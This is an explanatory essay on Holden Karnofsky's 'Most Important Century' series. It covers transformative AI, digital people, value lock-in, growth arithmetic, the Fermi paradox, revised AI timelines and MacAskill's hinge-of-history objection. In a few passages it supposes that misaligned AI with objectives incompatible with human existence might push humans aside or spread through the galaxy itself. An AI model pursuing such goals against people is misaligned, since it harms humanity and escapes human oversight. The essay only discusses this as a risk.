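# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and its case that we live at a pivotal time

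## What the series claims and why it calls every view of the future "wild"

The "Most Important Century" series is a set of posts that the American philanthropist Holden Karnofsky published in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. It argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because advanced AI may speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives within decades. Karnofsky had spent most of his career looking for ways to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities in global health and development with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes bigger risks. He was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy when the series ran. On his summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he admitted that the thesis was very far from where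 he had expected to end up.

Karnofsky's outline, *"Most important century" series*, describes eleven posts, many of which condense longer reports by other people. The opening posts consider how humanity might eventually spread across the galaxy, perhaps in the form of software, whether in a hundred years or a hundred thousand. In *This can't go on* (3 August 2021), Karnofsky began to argue that this century, and not just this era, is remarkable, on the ground that economic growth cannot continue at its present rate for long. The next posts describe the kind of AI that could bring about that distant future much sooner, and estimate when someone might build it. The estimates end with *AI timelines* (7 September 2021), and two closing posts discuss what people should do in response. In later supplements, Karnofsky discussed what he saw as the weakest points of the case.

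### The terms

By transformative AI, Karnofsky means "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he describes the Industrial Revolution as the most recent event on that scale, after the emergence of humans and the Agricultural Revolution. He concentrates on one kind of transformative AI, which he calls PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA might be one system or a collection of systems, each good at part of the job, and it need not amount to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full breadth of human abilities. It would be transformative because the number of human minds now limits the pace of innovation, while PASTA systems could copy themselves and some of their ideas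 would be for making more and better PASTA systems.

These definitions are loose. They do not specify how much faster science would have to advance, and two people who bet on the year a "qualitatively different future" would arrive could easily disagree about who had won. Karnofsky conceded this to readers who pressed him, but said he had found no better way to describe what he had in mind.

Digital people are hypothetical conscious people who exist as software. They would live in virtual environments and could be copied, run at different speeds or reset. They matter to the argument partly because copying them could provide plenty of labor, including researchers, and partly because whoever runs a virtual environment would control it completely.

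That control leads to value lock-in, where whoever holds power can keep their values in force for an extremely long time, which for Karnofsky could mean billions of years. *Weak point in "most important century"* gives several reasons why past emperors who wanted this failed to achieve it. Rulers die, and new generations bring new values. No government can watch everything, droughts and other natural shocks disrupt societies, and many governments want to improve society more than they want to keep it the same. Digital people would weaken most of these obstacles. They need not age, the operator of a server could monitor everyone on it, and a system that kept several copies of anything important could detect a change and undo it.

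War is harder to rule out, since technology does not obviously stop societies from attacking one another, an objection raised on the blog Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky replied that a lead of a few months in developing PASTA might become the equivalent of centuries of scientific advantage, enough to leave one power in charge. Alternatively, rivals might divide the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack. Even continued competition might have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little but compete for resources. He also argued that a society that rejects lock-in has to keep rejecting it forever, whereas one that wants it may need only a few years to bring it about. This last argument is the strongest, though it assumes that an attempt at lock-in would succeed. Karnofsky called his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and noted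 that no in-depth technical report supported it.

### Two senses of "most important", and their odds

Karnofsky distinguished two meanings of his title in a supplement, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, this is the most important century for humans as we know them, because during it they cease to be the main force in world events. Digital people might outnumber and outpace them, misaligned AI (AI with its own objectives that are incompatible with human existence) might push them aside, or civilization might end. In any of these cases, the people alive beforehand have the last chance to shape what follows. In the stronger sense, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever takes over founds stable civilizations, with locked-in values, that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

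The odds come from a chain of three steps that Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, set out as rough beliefs. He gave transformative AI about a 2/3 chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he thought it at least 1/2 likely that a world run by digital people, misaligned AI or something equally strange would soon follow. Given such a world, he put at least 1/2 on its dominant force being able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplied out, the steps give:

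- weaker sense: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%
- stronger sense: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

Karnofsky rounds these to 15–30%, which he gives as the probability that his title is true "in one sense or another". Each end of the range belongs to a different claim, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. In his chain of reasoning, the stronger sense presupposes the weaker, so the probability that the century qualifies in at least one sense is the higher figure. Both figures are also minimums, because he qualifies each with "at least".

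The chain has a gap at its end, because a society could be able to create a stable civilization and choose not to. That would satisfy the third step without making this century the most important for the galaxy, since the stronger sense holds, according to the supplement, only if enough of the locking in happens this century. Karnofsky might fall back here on his asymmetry. He also says in the supplement on lock-in that choosing an open future when a closed one was available would itself be the most important choice ever made. That is reasonable, but it stretches the stronger sense to cover nearly everything that could happen once lock-in is possible.

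No step in the argument compares this century with any other. When the posts came out, readers pointed out that showing AI will transform the world doesn't show that no other century will matter as much. If AI brings about a revolution as large as the industrial one, several more of that size might follow before anything like a stable galactic civilization. The number of such revolutions could change the probability that this century is the most important by a factor of ten, while making little difference to what anyone should do now. The most important century could also be a past one. If the twentieth century's wars settled which powers would be in a position to build AI, perhaps the better opportunities have already gone.

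Karnofsky replied that earlier centuries did affect the coming transition, but so chaotically that nobody living then could have steered it. He also expected many of the later revolutions to fall within this century, since PASTA would speed up everything else. In the supplement, he imagines a bacterium claiming to live in the most important five-billion-year period, a witness to the Scientific Revolution claiming the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 claiming the most important decade. All three could be right, because each period falls within the one before. The reply works if the acceleration is steep enough to fit most of the remaining upheaval into the next eighty years. Otherwise, the series' title could be false even if AI turns out to be as momentous as Karnofsky says.

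Karnofsky explains in a supplement that he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a "wake-up call" about how high the stakes seem. If he proved wrong about the title but right about the general picture, he would still consider the series "importantly right". Some readers preferred "extraordinarily important century", but he told them it did not convey the strength of the claim. In the supplement on lock-in, he repeats that he cares more about drawing attention to neglected issues than about whether the title comes true, though he cares about both. He also notes that the title could still be true in its weaker sense even if lock-in is impossible.

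Some critics see this as an evasion. They complain that the series never says how to measure a century's importance, that it mixes the definition of "most important" with the reasons for thinking this century qualifies, and that the claim is so vague it can shift to fit whichever argument the reader finds persuasive. One commenter on a dissenting post, *Why this isn't the most important century*, proposed dropping the words "most important". The complaint is largely fair. The supplement does suggest a partial criterion by describing the century as the best opportunity humans will have to influence a large future, and one could in principle compare centuries by the opportunity each offered. But Karnofsky gives no way to measure that opportunity, and he assigns probabilities to events rather than to the claim that this century matters more than others.

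Critics have been less fair about rigor. They quote Karnofsky's phrase "as much rigor as possible" against the informality of his posts, but on the summary page the phrase describes a habit of mind he had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, not the standard he wrote the posts to. Critics are still right that readers cannot check the investigation from the posts alone. Readers have to go to the reports behind the posts, and there is no such report for lock-in.

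### The argument from an empty galaxy

Many people first react to the size of the claim, before they get to its definitions. Karnofsky says this reaction was probably the biggest reason for his own years of doubt. Living at so significant a time seems very unlikely, and it seems more likely that the person announcing it has delusions of grandeur. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* tries to remove this objection by showing that nobody can avoid a strange conclusion. Karnofsky says he is not cheering for the conquest of space, which he thinks might be good or bad and might prevent other life from ever emerging.

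Karnofsky begins with a timeline of the galaxy. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and nearly all of that time passed without any sign of intelligent life. If a productivity explosion comes by 2100, humanity or its digital descendants could soon start sending out spacecraft that mine materials, build robots and computers, and found settlements around other stars. Karnofsky divides the distance to the galaxy's outer edge by the speed of a fast existing spaceship and estimates that filling the galaxy would take about 1.4 billion years. He suspects that this is a massive overestimate, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives a much lower range of 1 to 100 million years. After that, the galaxy might stay populated for tens of billions of years. On this timeline, the present lies at the very start of a brief transition from a nearly lifeless galaxy to a full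 one, and people alive today are among the first of a vast number of persons.

The view Karnofsky calls "conservative," which may appeal to someone who finds this absurd, is that the technology will come, but not soon. It also implies that we live at the start of the great expansion. The technology might take 500 years, about as long as has passed since the Scientific Revolution began. Or progress might stall, civilizations might rise and fall, and the spacecraft might leave in 100,000 years, ten times as long as human civilization has existed so far. Even 100,000 years is less than a hundred-thousandth of the age of the universe, too short to fill a single pixel of the chart.

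The other alternative is the "skeptical" view that neither humanity nor anything descended from it will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky considers several possible reasons. Settling other planets may be effectively impossible, or people may never want to do it, or may stop one another. Settlements may not last. Humanity may destroy itself, although if misaligned AI destroys it, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead. Aliens may get there before us, but they have had more than 13 billion years to do so and, on Karnofsky's timeline, have only about 1.5 billion left. Or they may already be here and hiding, in which case they are not using the energy of any star we can see, even though it could serve any purpose, including defense against species like ours. We may also be living in a simulation.

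Karnofsky thinks these possibilities are together more than 50% likely. But he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology, what people will choose over the very long run, or extinction or aliens.

Karnofsky therefore concludes that every view of humanity's future is wild. He would not have found our situation wild if we had been born into a crowded galaxy with a long history of settlement, or into a world where computers and space travel looked hopeless. Instead, expansion looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty.

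The tension between those two facts is close to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where all the aliens were. With so many stars, even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, some of which should be visible. Karnofsky relies on what he considers the best available analysis, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which traces the puzzle to the way people use the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. People usually insert one best guess for each factor, as though its value were known.

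A toy example shows what goes wrong. In it, the chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which might lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When each factor is instead drawn at random from its range many times, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty, so an empty galaxy is not very surprising. The average number of civilizations is still 100, because a minority of the galaxies are very crowded.

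The real uncertainties are far wider than those in the toy example. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins at 200 orders of magnitude or more, because nobody knows how improbable the chemical steps were. When they recombined other scientists' published guesses, they got an average of 53 million civilizations in the galaxy, but also a 30% chance that ours is the only one there and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

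Karnofsky concludes that intelligent life is probably extremely rare, and that our species has therefore already taken the hardest steps toward a galactic civilization. This goes further than the analysis by Sandberg and colleagues, which shows that an empty sky should not surprise us and gives no reason for pessimism about human survival. An empty sky gives no reason for optimism either, because if life hardly ever starts, the sky will look empty whether the steps still ahead of us are easy or nearly impossible. Those steps have to be judged on other evidence.

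Some explanations of the paradox place the obstacle ahead of us. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes that we see no one because intelligent civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth, which would make a galactic future less likely. Sandberg and colleagues object to explanations of this type because the obstacle would have to stop practically every civilization. If 99% destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still be enough to leave the paradox unresolved. A shortage of resources is more plausible as a universal obstacle than a shared alien psychology, but a limit on exponential growth does not rule out slow growth, and the galaxy is old enough for slow growth to have filled it. Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because they would suggest that whatever had stopped others from expanding would stop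 us too.

The argument works best against someone who accepts a distant galactic future but rejects Karnofsky's version only because it makes the present too special. That person's own view makes the present almost as special, at least on a chart of billions of years. But the conservative view's 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, and the series is about one of them. Karnofsky partly concedes this when he writes that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation in particular". In the later post on the burden of proof, he estimates that considerations of this sort give any single century only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for launching a galactic civilization.

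The argument is even weaker against the skeptic. Karnofsky calls the conservative's view wild because it puts us in an extraordinary position, but he calls the skeptic's view wild in a different sense, because he thinks it is overconfident. A skeptic could expect the expansion to fail without being sure that any particular obstacle would stop it. Six independent obstacles, each with a 40% chance of being fatal, would together stop it about 95% of the time. The obstacles on Karnofsky's list may be less likely to be fatal than that, or may overlap, but showing this would require arguing about each one, which he says he does not intend to do in depth. As it stands, he has ruled out near-certainty that the galaxy will stay empty, though he himself thinks it more likely than not that we will never fill it.

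By Karnofsky's figures, the chance that anything from Earth ever spreads through the galaxy is below 50%, and the chance that this century settles the character of a galaxy-wide civilization is at least 17%. Together, these imply that more than a third of the probability he gives to a galactic future depends on what happens before 2100. He needs the claims about economic growth and AI to single out those decades, because the emptiness of the galaxy gives no reason to focus on them.

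## Why AI might make this century the decisive one

Karnofsky's case that this century is special, and not just this era, starts with arithmetic about economic growth. *This Can't Go On* supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries and a little below the world rate. The economy would then double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years and some 234 doublings, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way contains at most about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, based on a high estimate of its mass and the assumption that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. The arithmetic is correct, and it even overstates the number of atoms within reach, because no ship could travel more than 8,200 light-years in that time and the galaxy's estimated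 radius is 129,000 light-years.

*More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* reports that some readers found the conclusion too obvious to need stating, while others thought human creativity could go on improving life without using more material. Karnofsky had already allowed for the second view in the original post, where he accepted that some future technology might support several world economies per atom, but only after a transformation of society larger than any in history so far. Readers who insist that growth can continue would therefore have to accept a future at least as strange as the one he describes.

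Another common response, which prompted Karnofsky to write *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, was that people could start worrying in a few thousand years. This is a better objection, because if growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries, that only shows that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever. That is far fewer than the thousand centuries left open by the argument from the empty galaxy, but it doesn't single out this one.

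The number falls further only if growth speeds up. Karnofsky describes three ways the present rate could end: growth could fade (stagnation), a catastrophe could destroy the economy (collapse), or growth could accelerate until it met physical limits (explosion). An economy that doubled every year would reach the atomic limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20. If an explosion began in the next few decades, nearly all remaining growth would therefore happen within two or three centuries at the slower of those speeds, and within this century at the faster. To argue for this century, Karnofsky must identify something that could cause such an explosion and give a reason to expect it soon.

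### How population growth drove the economy, and why it stopped

Karnofsky discusses the cause in an earlier post, *The Duplicator*, which asks what would happen to the economy if we had the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Economists usually treat output as the product of labor, capital (machines, energy and so on) and productivity, which is how much the labor and capital yield. Extra people add labor, and they also have ideas, which raise productivity. For most of history, higher output allowed people to have more children, and the larger population had more ideas, which raised output further. As a result, growth got faster as the economy got larger.

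In the post's simple example of this mechanism, 100 people produce 100 units of goods, every 10 units are used to make one new copy of a person, and the ideas of each hundred people raise productivity by 5% a year. Output grows by about 15% in the first year and is doubling annually by about the fifteenth. If the number of people stays at 100, growth stays at 5% a year.

Something close to the second case actually happened. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change to about 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a shift known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population, which broke the feedback loop. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year with no sign of acceleration.

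Either the Duplicator or PASTA would restore the feedback loop. Society could turn output into more researchers by building more computers instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

Two things could still prevent an explosion. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the number of minds would have to grow faster than the difficulty. AI may also fail to replace people completely. Davidson discusses the possibility that a few tasks that nobody can automate would hold back the rest. For example, a million AI chemists would not bring a drug to market much sooner if the clinical trials still took years.

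### The forecasts Karnofsky relied on in 2021

To estimate the timing, Karnofsky drew on several forecasts, most of them produced at Open Philanthropy. The "biological anchors" report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated a date most directly. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that people do, then projected when this would become cheap enough that someone would probably pay for it. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

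Karnofsky compared Ajeya Cotra's forecast with a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would reach human level. His own estimates were close to both. The survey is weaker evidence than its precise percentages suggest, because a minority of respondents were asked a slightly different version of the question and gave much later dates.

| Chance of transformative AI | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
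|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about 2/3 |

Two further reports examined economic history to see whether explosive growth this century would break too sharply with the past to be taken seriously. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Steady exponential growth fits these figures badly because the growth rate has risen. According to Davidson, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

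A curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger fits much better, but it reaches infinity on a particular date. Roodman added random shocks to represent plagues and wars, hoping they would make the infinity avoidable. He simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019 onward, and nearly all of them reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. Karnofsky summarized the result as explosive growth by 2043–2065. Since output cannot be infinite, he took this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit its limits.

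Roodman did not put much faith in the date. He called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, and added, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." He tested it by predicting each observation using only earlier data. Its predictions were far too low for the 19th-century boom and too high for every observation since 1990. He also recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population growth and found, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

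Davidson asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which Open Philanthropy summarized as doubling every two or three years. He concluded that such growth was "plausible but far from certain" and that stagnation was also highly plausible. Specialists surveyed on long-run growth were far more conservative. Each thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But nobody had shown them the longer history of growth or mentioned AI, and they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

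### The objection that growth is slowing down

The philosopher Magnus Vinding was the most persistent critic of this part of the series. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he pointed out that most economists expect growth to decline, that each new discovery seems to take more research than the last, and that many machines are close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90% of their energy input into work. He also noted that Roodman's model had overpredicted growth since 1980 and that the error was growing.

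In the comments on one of Karnofsky's posts, Vinding added an argument he had not seen elsewhere. He looked at how growth changes each time the economy doubles, rather than from year to year. The world economy had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate had fallen from around 6% a year to around 3%. At every earlier stage of history, apart from brief fluctuations, three doublings had brought faster growth, so he suggested that growth may have already peaked. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is compatible with this argument. It finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run accelerating trend, although naively extending that trend would still point to massive increases this century.

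Karnofsky accepted most of this. He said that from economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. The evidence about AI took him above 50%. He said the growth models he cited already allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, so the objection would need numbers to show that the effect was strong enough. He also needed only enough acceleration to produce something as transformative as digital people, not a hundredfold improvement in motors or solar panels.

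The reply succeeds on the slowdown, because the theory predicts one once people stop having more children as they get richer. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has grown at only a constant rate. The same models predict stagnation if the number of researchers stops growing along with the population, and explosive growth if AI adds researchers without limit. Vinding suspected that most of the important insights might already have been found, in which case even unlimited researchers would not help. Growth statistics cannot settle this, because the supply of researchers has always been limited.

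But the reply leaves Karnofsky's case dependent on forecasts about AI, because by his own figures twelve thousand years of economic history get him to 10% at most. Vinding doubted those forecasts too, mainly because of hardware. He observed that the world's fastest supercomputers had fallen behind their old trend since about 2013. He thought the rapid growth in computation for the largest AI training runs had ended in 2018, and he cited DeepMind's losses of more than a billion dollars over three years as a sign that nobody could keep paying for it. This criticism applied to Biological anchors because its dates depended on when training a very large model would become affordable.

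### How the forecasts look in late 2026

AI companies' revenue has since weakened the worry about money. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.

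Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median estimate was about 28 years too late, and Karnofsky had relied on an earlier survey of the same profession.

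Cotra has been revising her expectations in the same direction. In January 2026 she predicted that by December the best AI models would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She withdrew this forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development during 2026. Her biological anchors report had given a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036. Transformative AI is a different milestone, but automated AI research is the most likely route to it.

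Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel polled in April and May about artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, close to the 2060 that Karnofsky gave five years earlier.

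This arguably supports his estimate, but the panel's record on nearer-term questions suggests that its dates are too late. Its members predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A model passed three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Capability and economic effect

Almost none of this progress is visible yet in the wider economy. Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected by this point. At the end of 2025 AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks, though most forecasters had predicted even less. One reason may be that many software projects are hard to hand over. Cotra notes that AI agents have written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months, but those tasks came with very precise specifications. She guesses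 that dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could carry out without understanding the whole might take two months.

In the feedback loop, ideas must become output before output can pay for more researchers. AI now supplies ideas in mathematics, but these do not by themselves produce physical output such as data centers. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still obtains a median explosion date of 2047 from his model. He contrasts this with the reasonable conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. That date is 21 years away, and GDP figures show no sign of an explosion.

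However, Karnofsky's argument does not require the whole economy to speed up first. He expected some of PASTA's ideas to be about making better PASTA, and this feedback loop within AI research is much shorter than one through the whole economy, since a better training method can improve the next model in months. There are signs that the shorter loop has started. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

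Based on that estimate, Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Such a system would still fall short of PASTA, which must also speed up the rest of science. The hard-to-automate tasks most likely to hold everything else back are in slow physical work, such as running experiments in biology or materials science.

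## MacAskill's argument against a special century and Karnofsky's answer

How much the evidence about AI should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the conclusion seemed beforehand. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, thinks that claims like Karnofsky's should start from a tiny probability. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had written that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill also had in mind Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect the first superintelligent AI to determine the whole future. The paper appeared a year before the "Most Important Century" series, and MacAskill named Karnofsky among the people who had most influenced it.

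### Influence and the choice between spending and investing

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investing. He chose this definition to help longtermists, who think that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly when deciding what to do now. If civilization may last for billions of years, longtermists who wait two centuries lose almost none of the future they hope to improve. Meanwhile, at a real return of 5% a year, their money would grow about 17,000-fold. They therefore have a reason to invest, unless today's opportunities are much better than later ones will be.

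For MacAskill, how influential a time is depends on people's knowledge as well as their opportunities. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at what he calls a pivotal time but not an influential one.

As MacAskill defines it, the hinge of history claim is that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This is stronger than Parfit's claim, which covered the next few centuries. MacAskill limits it to people alive today because a donor who expects the best opportunities to come in 200 years still has a reason to wait.

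### Why the starting probability is so low

To set the prior, MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. By the same principle, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland, if you live there, is 100 in 5.4 million. Suppose people settle 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and each settlement has a billion people per century for a billion years. About a trillion trillion people will then live, and the chance of being among the million most influential is:

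10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

That is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and one common convention treats 100 as decisive. The case for living at the hinge consists of informal arguments about future events, and MacAskill doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial.

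Improbable things do happen. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who deals the cards can be confident of the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", because a reasonably plausible alternative would make it much more likely. If we seem to be living at the hinge of history, the alternative explanation is that we have reasoned badly. People notice the events of their own time most easily, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, claiming that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

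MacAskill quantified the problem in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, and one ordinary century in a hundred produces equally convincing signs, then the signs have a Bayes factor of 100. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. He considered one in a hundred conservative, because the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive to the people living through them.

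### How much it matters that we are early

Karnofsky restated the objection in terms of centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, any one century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

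Karnofsky answered that our century would be near the very start of a long galactic future, where the most important century is more likely to fall, so ours is not a randomly chosen one. He thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that a stable galactic civilization will be launched within the next 10,000 years, which averages about 1 in 1,000 for each of those 100 centuries.

MacAskill's own figures give nearly the same probability. He thinks the best argument for the hinge claim is that today's rapid growth cannot last, and that fast technological progress makes people more likely to soon discover whichever technologies decide the future. He says that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should put at least a 10% chance on our living in the most influential 10,000 years. He doesn't divide this by century, but spreading the 10%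 evenly again, over 100 centuries, gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance.

In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, but warned that the range felt "very made-up". Karnofsky's 15–30% is 15 to 300 times higher, a large gap but far smaller than the one between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10%. MacAskill had also started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and raised it at least a hundredfold because of informal observations, such as how early in history we live and the growth rate. Critics replied that he could hardly then dismiss the arguments about AI for being informal. They were right that informality alone is not enough reason to dismiss those arguments, although a growth rate is easier to check than a forecast of superintelligence.

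Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that most of the improbability comes from our being early, and we already know we are early. One reader turned this into a calculation using the 10 billion most influential people and the 100 billion earliest, out of a trillion trillion. A random person has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of being in the first group and a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being in the second. By Bayes' rule, an early person's chance of being among the most influential is one tenth of the share of influential people who lived early. If half of them did, the chance is 5%, however many people come later.

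Shlegeris concluded that anyone who still finds our position too improbable should suspect that the future is short or that we live in a simulation, rather than that early people lack influence. MacAskill agreed that living early calls for an enormous update, but he thought it unclear how many of the most influential people lived early, because later people will know more.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, objected to the uniform prior. In his comment on the 2019 post, he pointed out that some events, such as extinction or value lock-in, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. If such an event has an unknown but constant chance in each period, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance in the next period after n periods without it. Since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, the chance for this century is about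 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people rather than centuries. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 5%, or 2.5% under the variant of the rule he favored.

MacAskill replied that the result depends heavily on when the count begins, which could be the origin of mammals or the Industrial Revolution. Under the rule, the first human would also have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. And if there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 3/4, although one of them has to be. The last two objections work against a prior for "most influential", but not against a prior for a one-off event, where the remaining 1/4 is the chance that the event has not happened after the third person's turn. The problem with the start date remains in both cases. Ord's 5% is therefore a reasonable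 starting point for the probability of lock-in or extinction this century. Applying it to the hinge claim requires a further argument that such an event would make this the most influential time.

Ord also complained that MacAskill's prior would make extinction or lock-in this century almost impossible before anyone looked at the evidence. MacAskill later clarified that he assigned a low probability only to the combined claim that we are at the hinge and have an enormous future. But an objection in Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) applies to that claim. If being at the hinge guarantees an enormous future, then anyone who knew we were there could stop worrying about extinction, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

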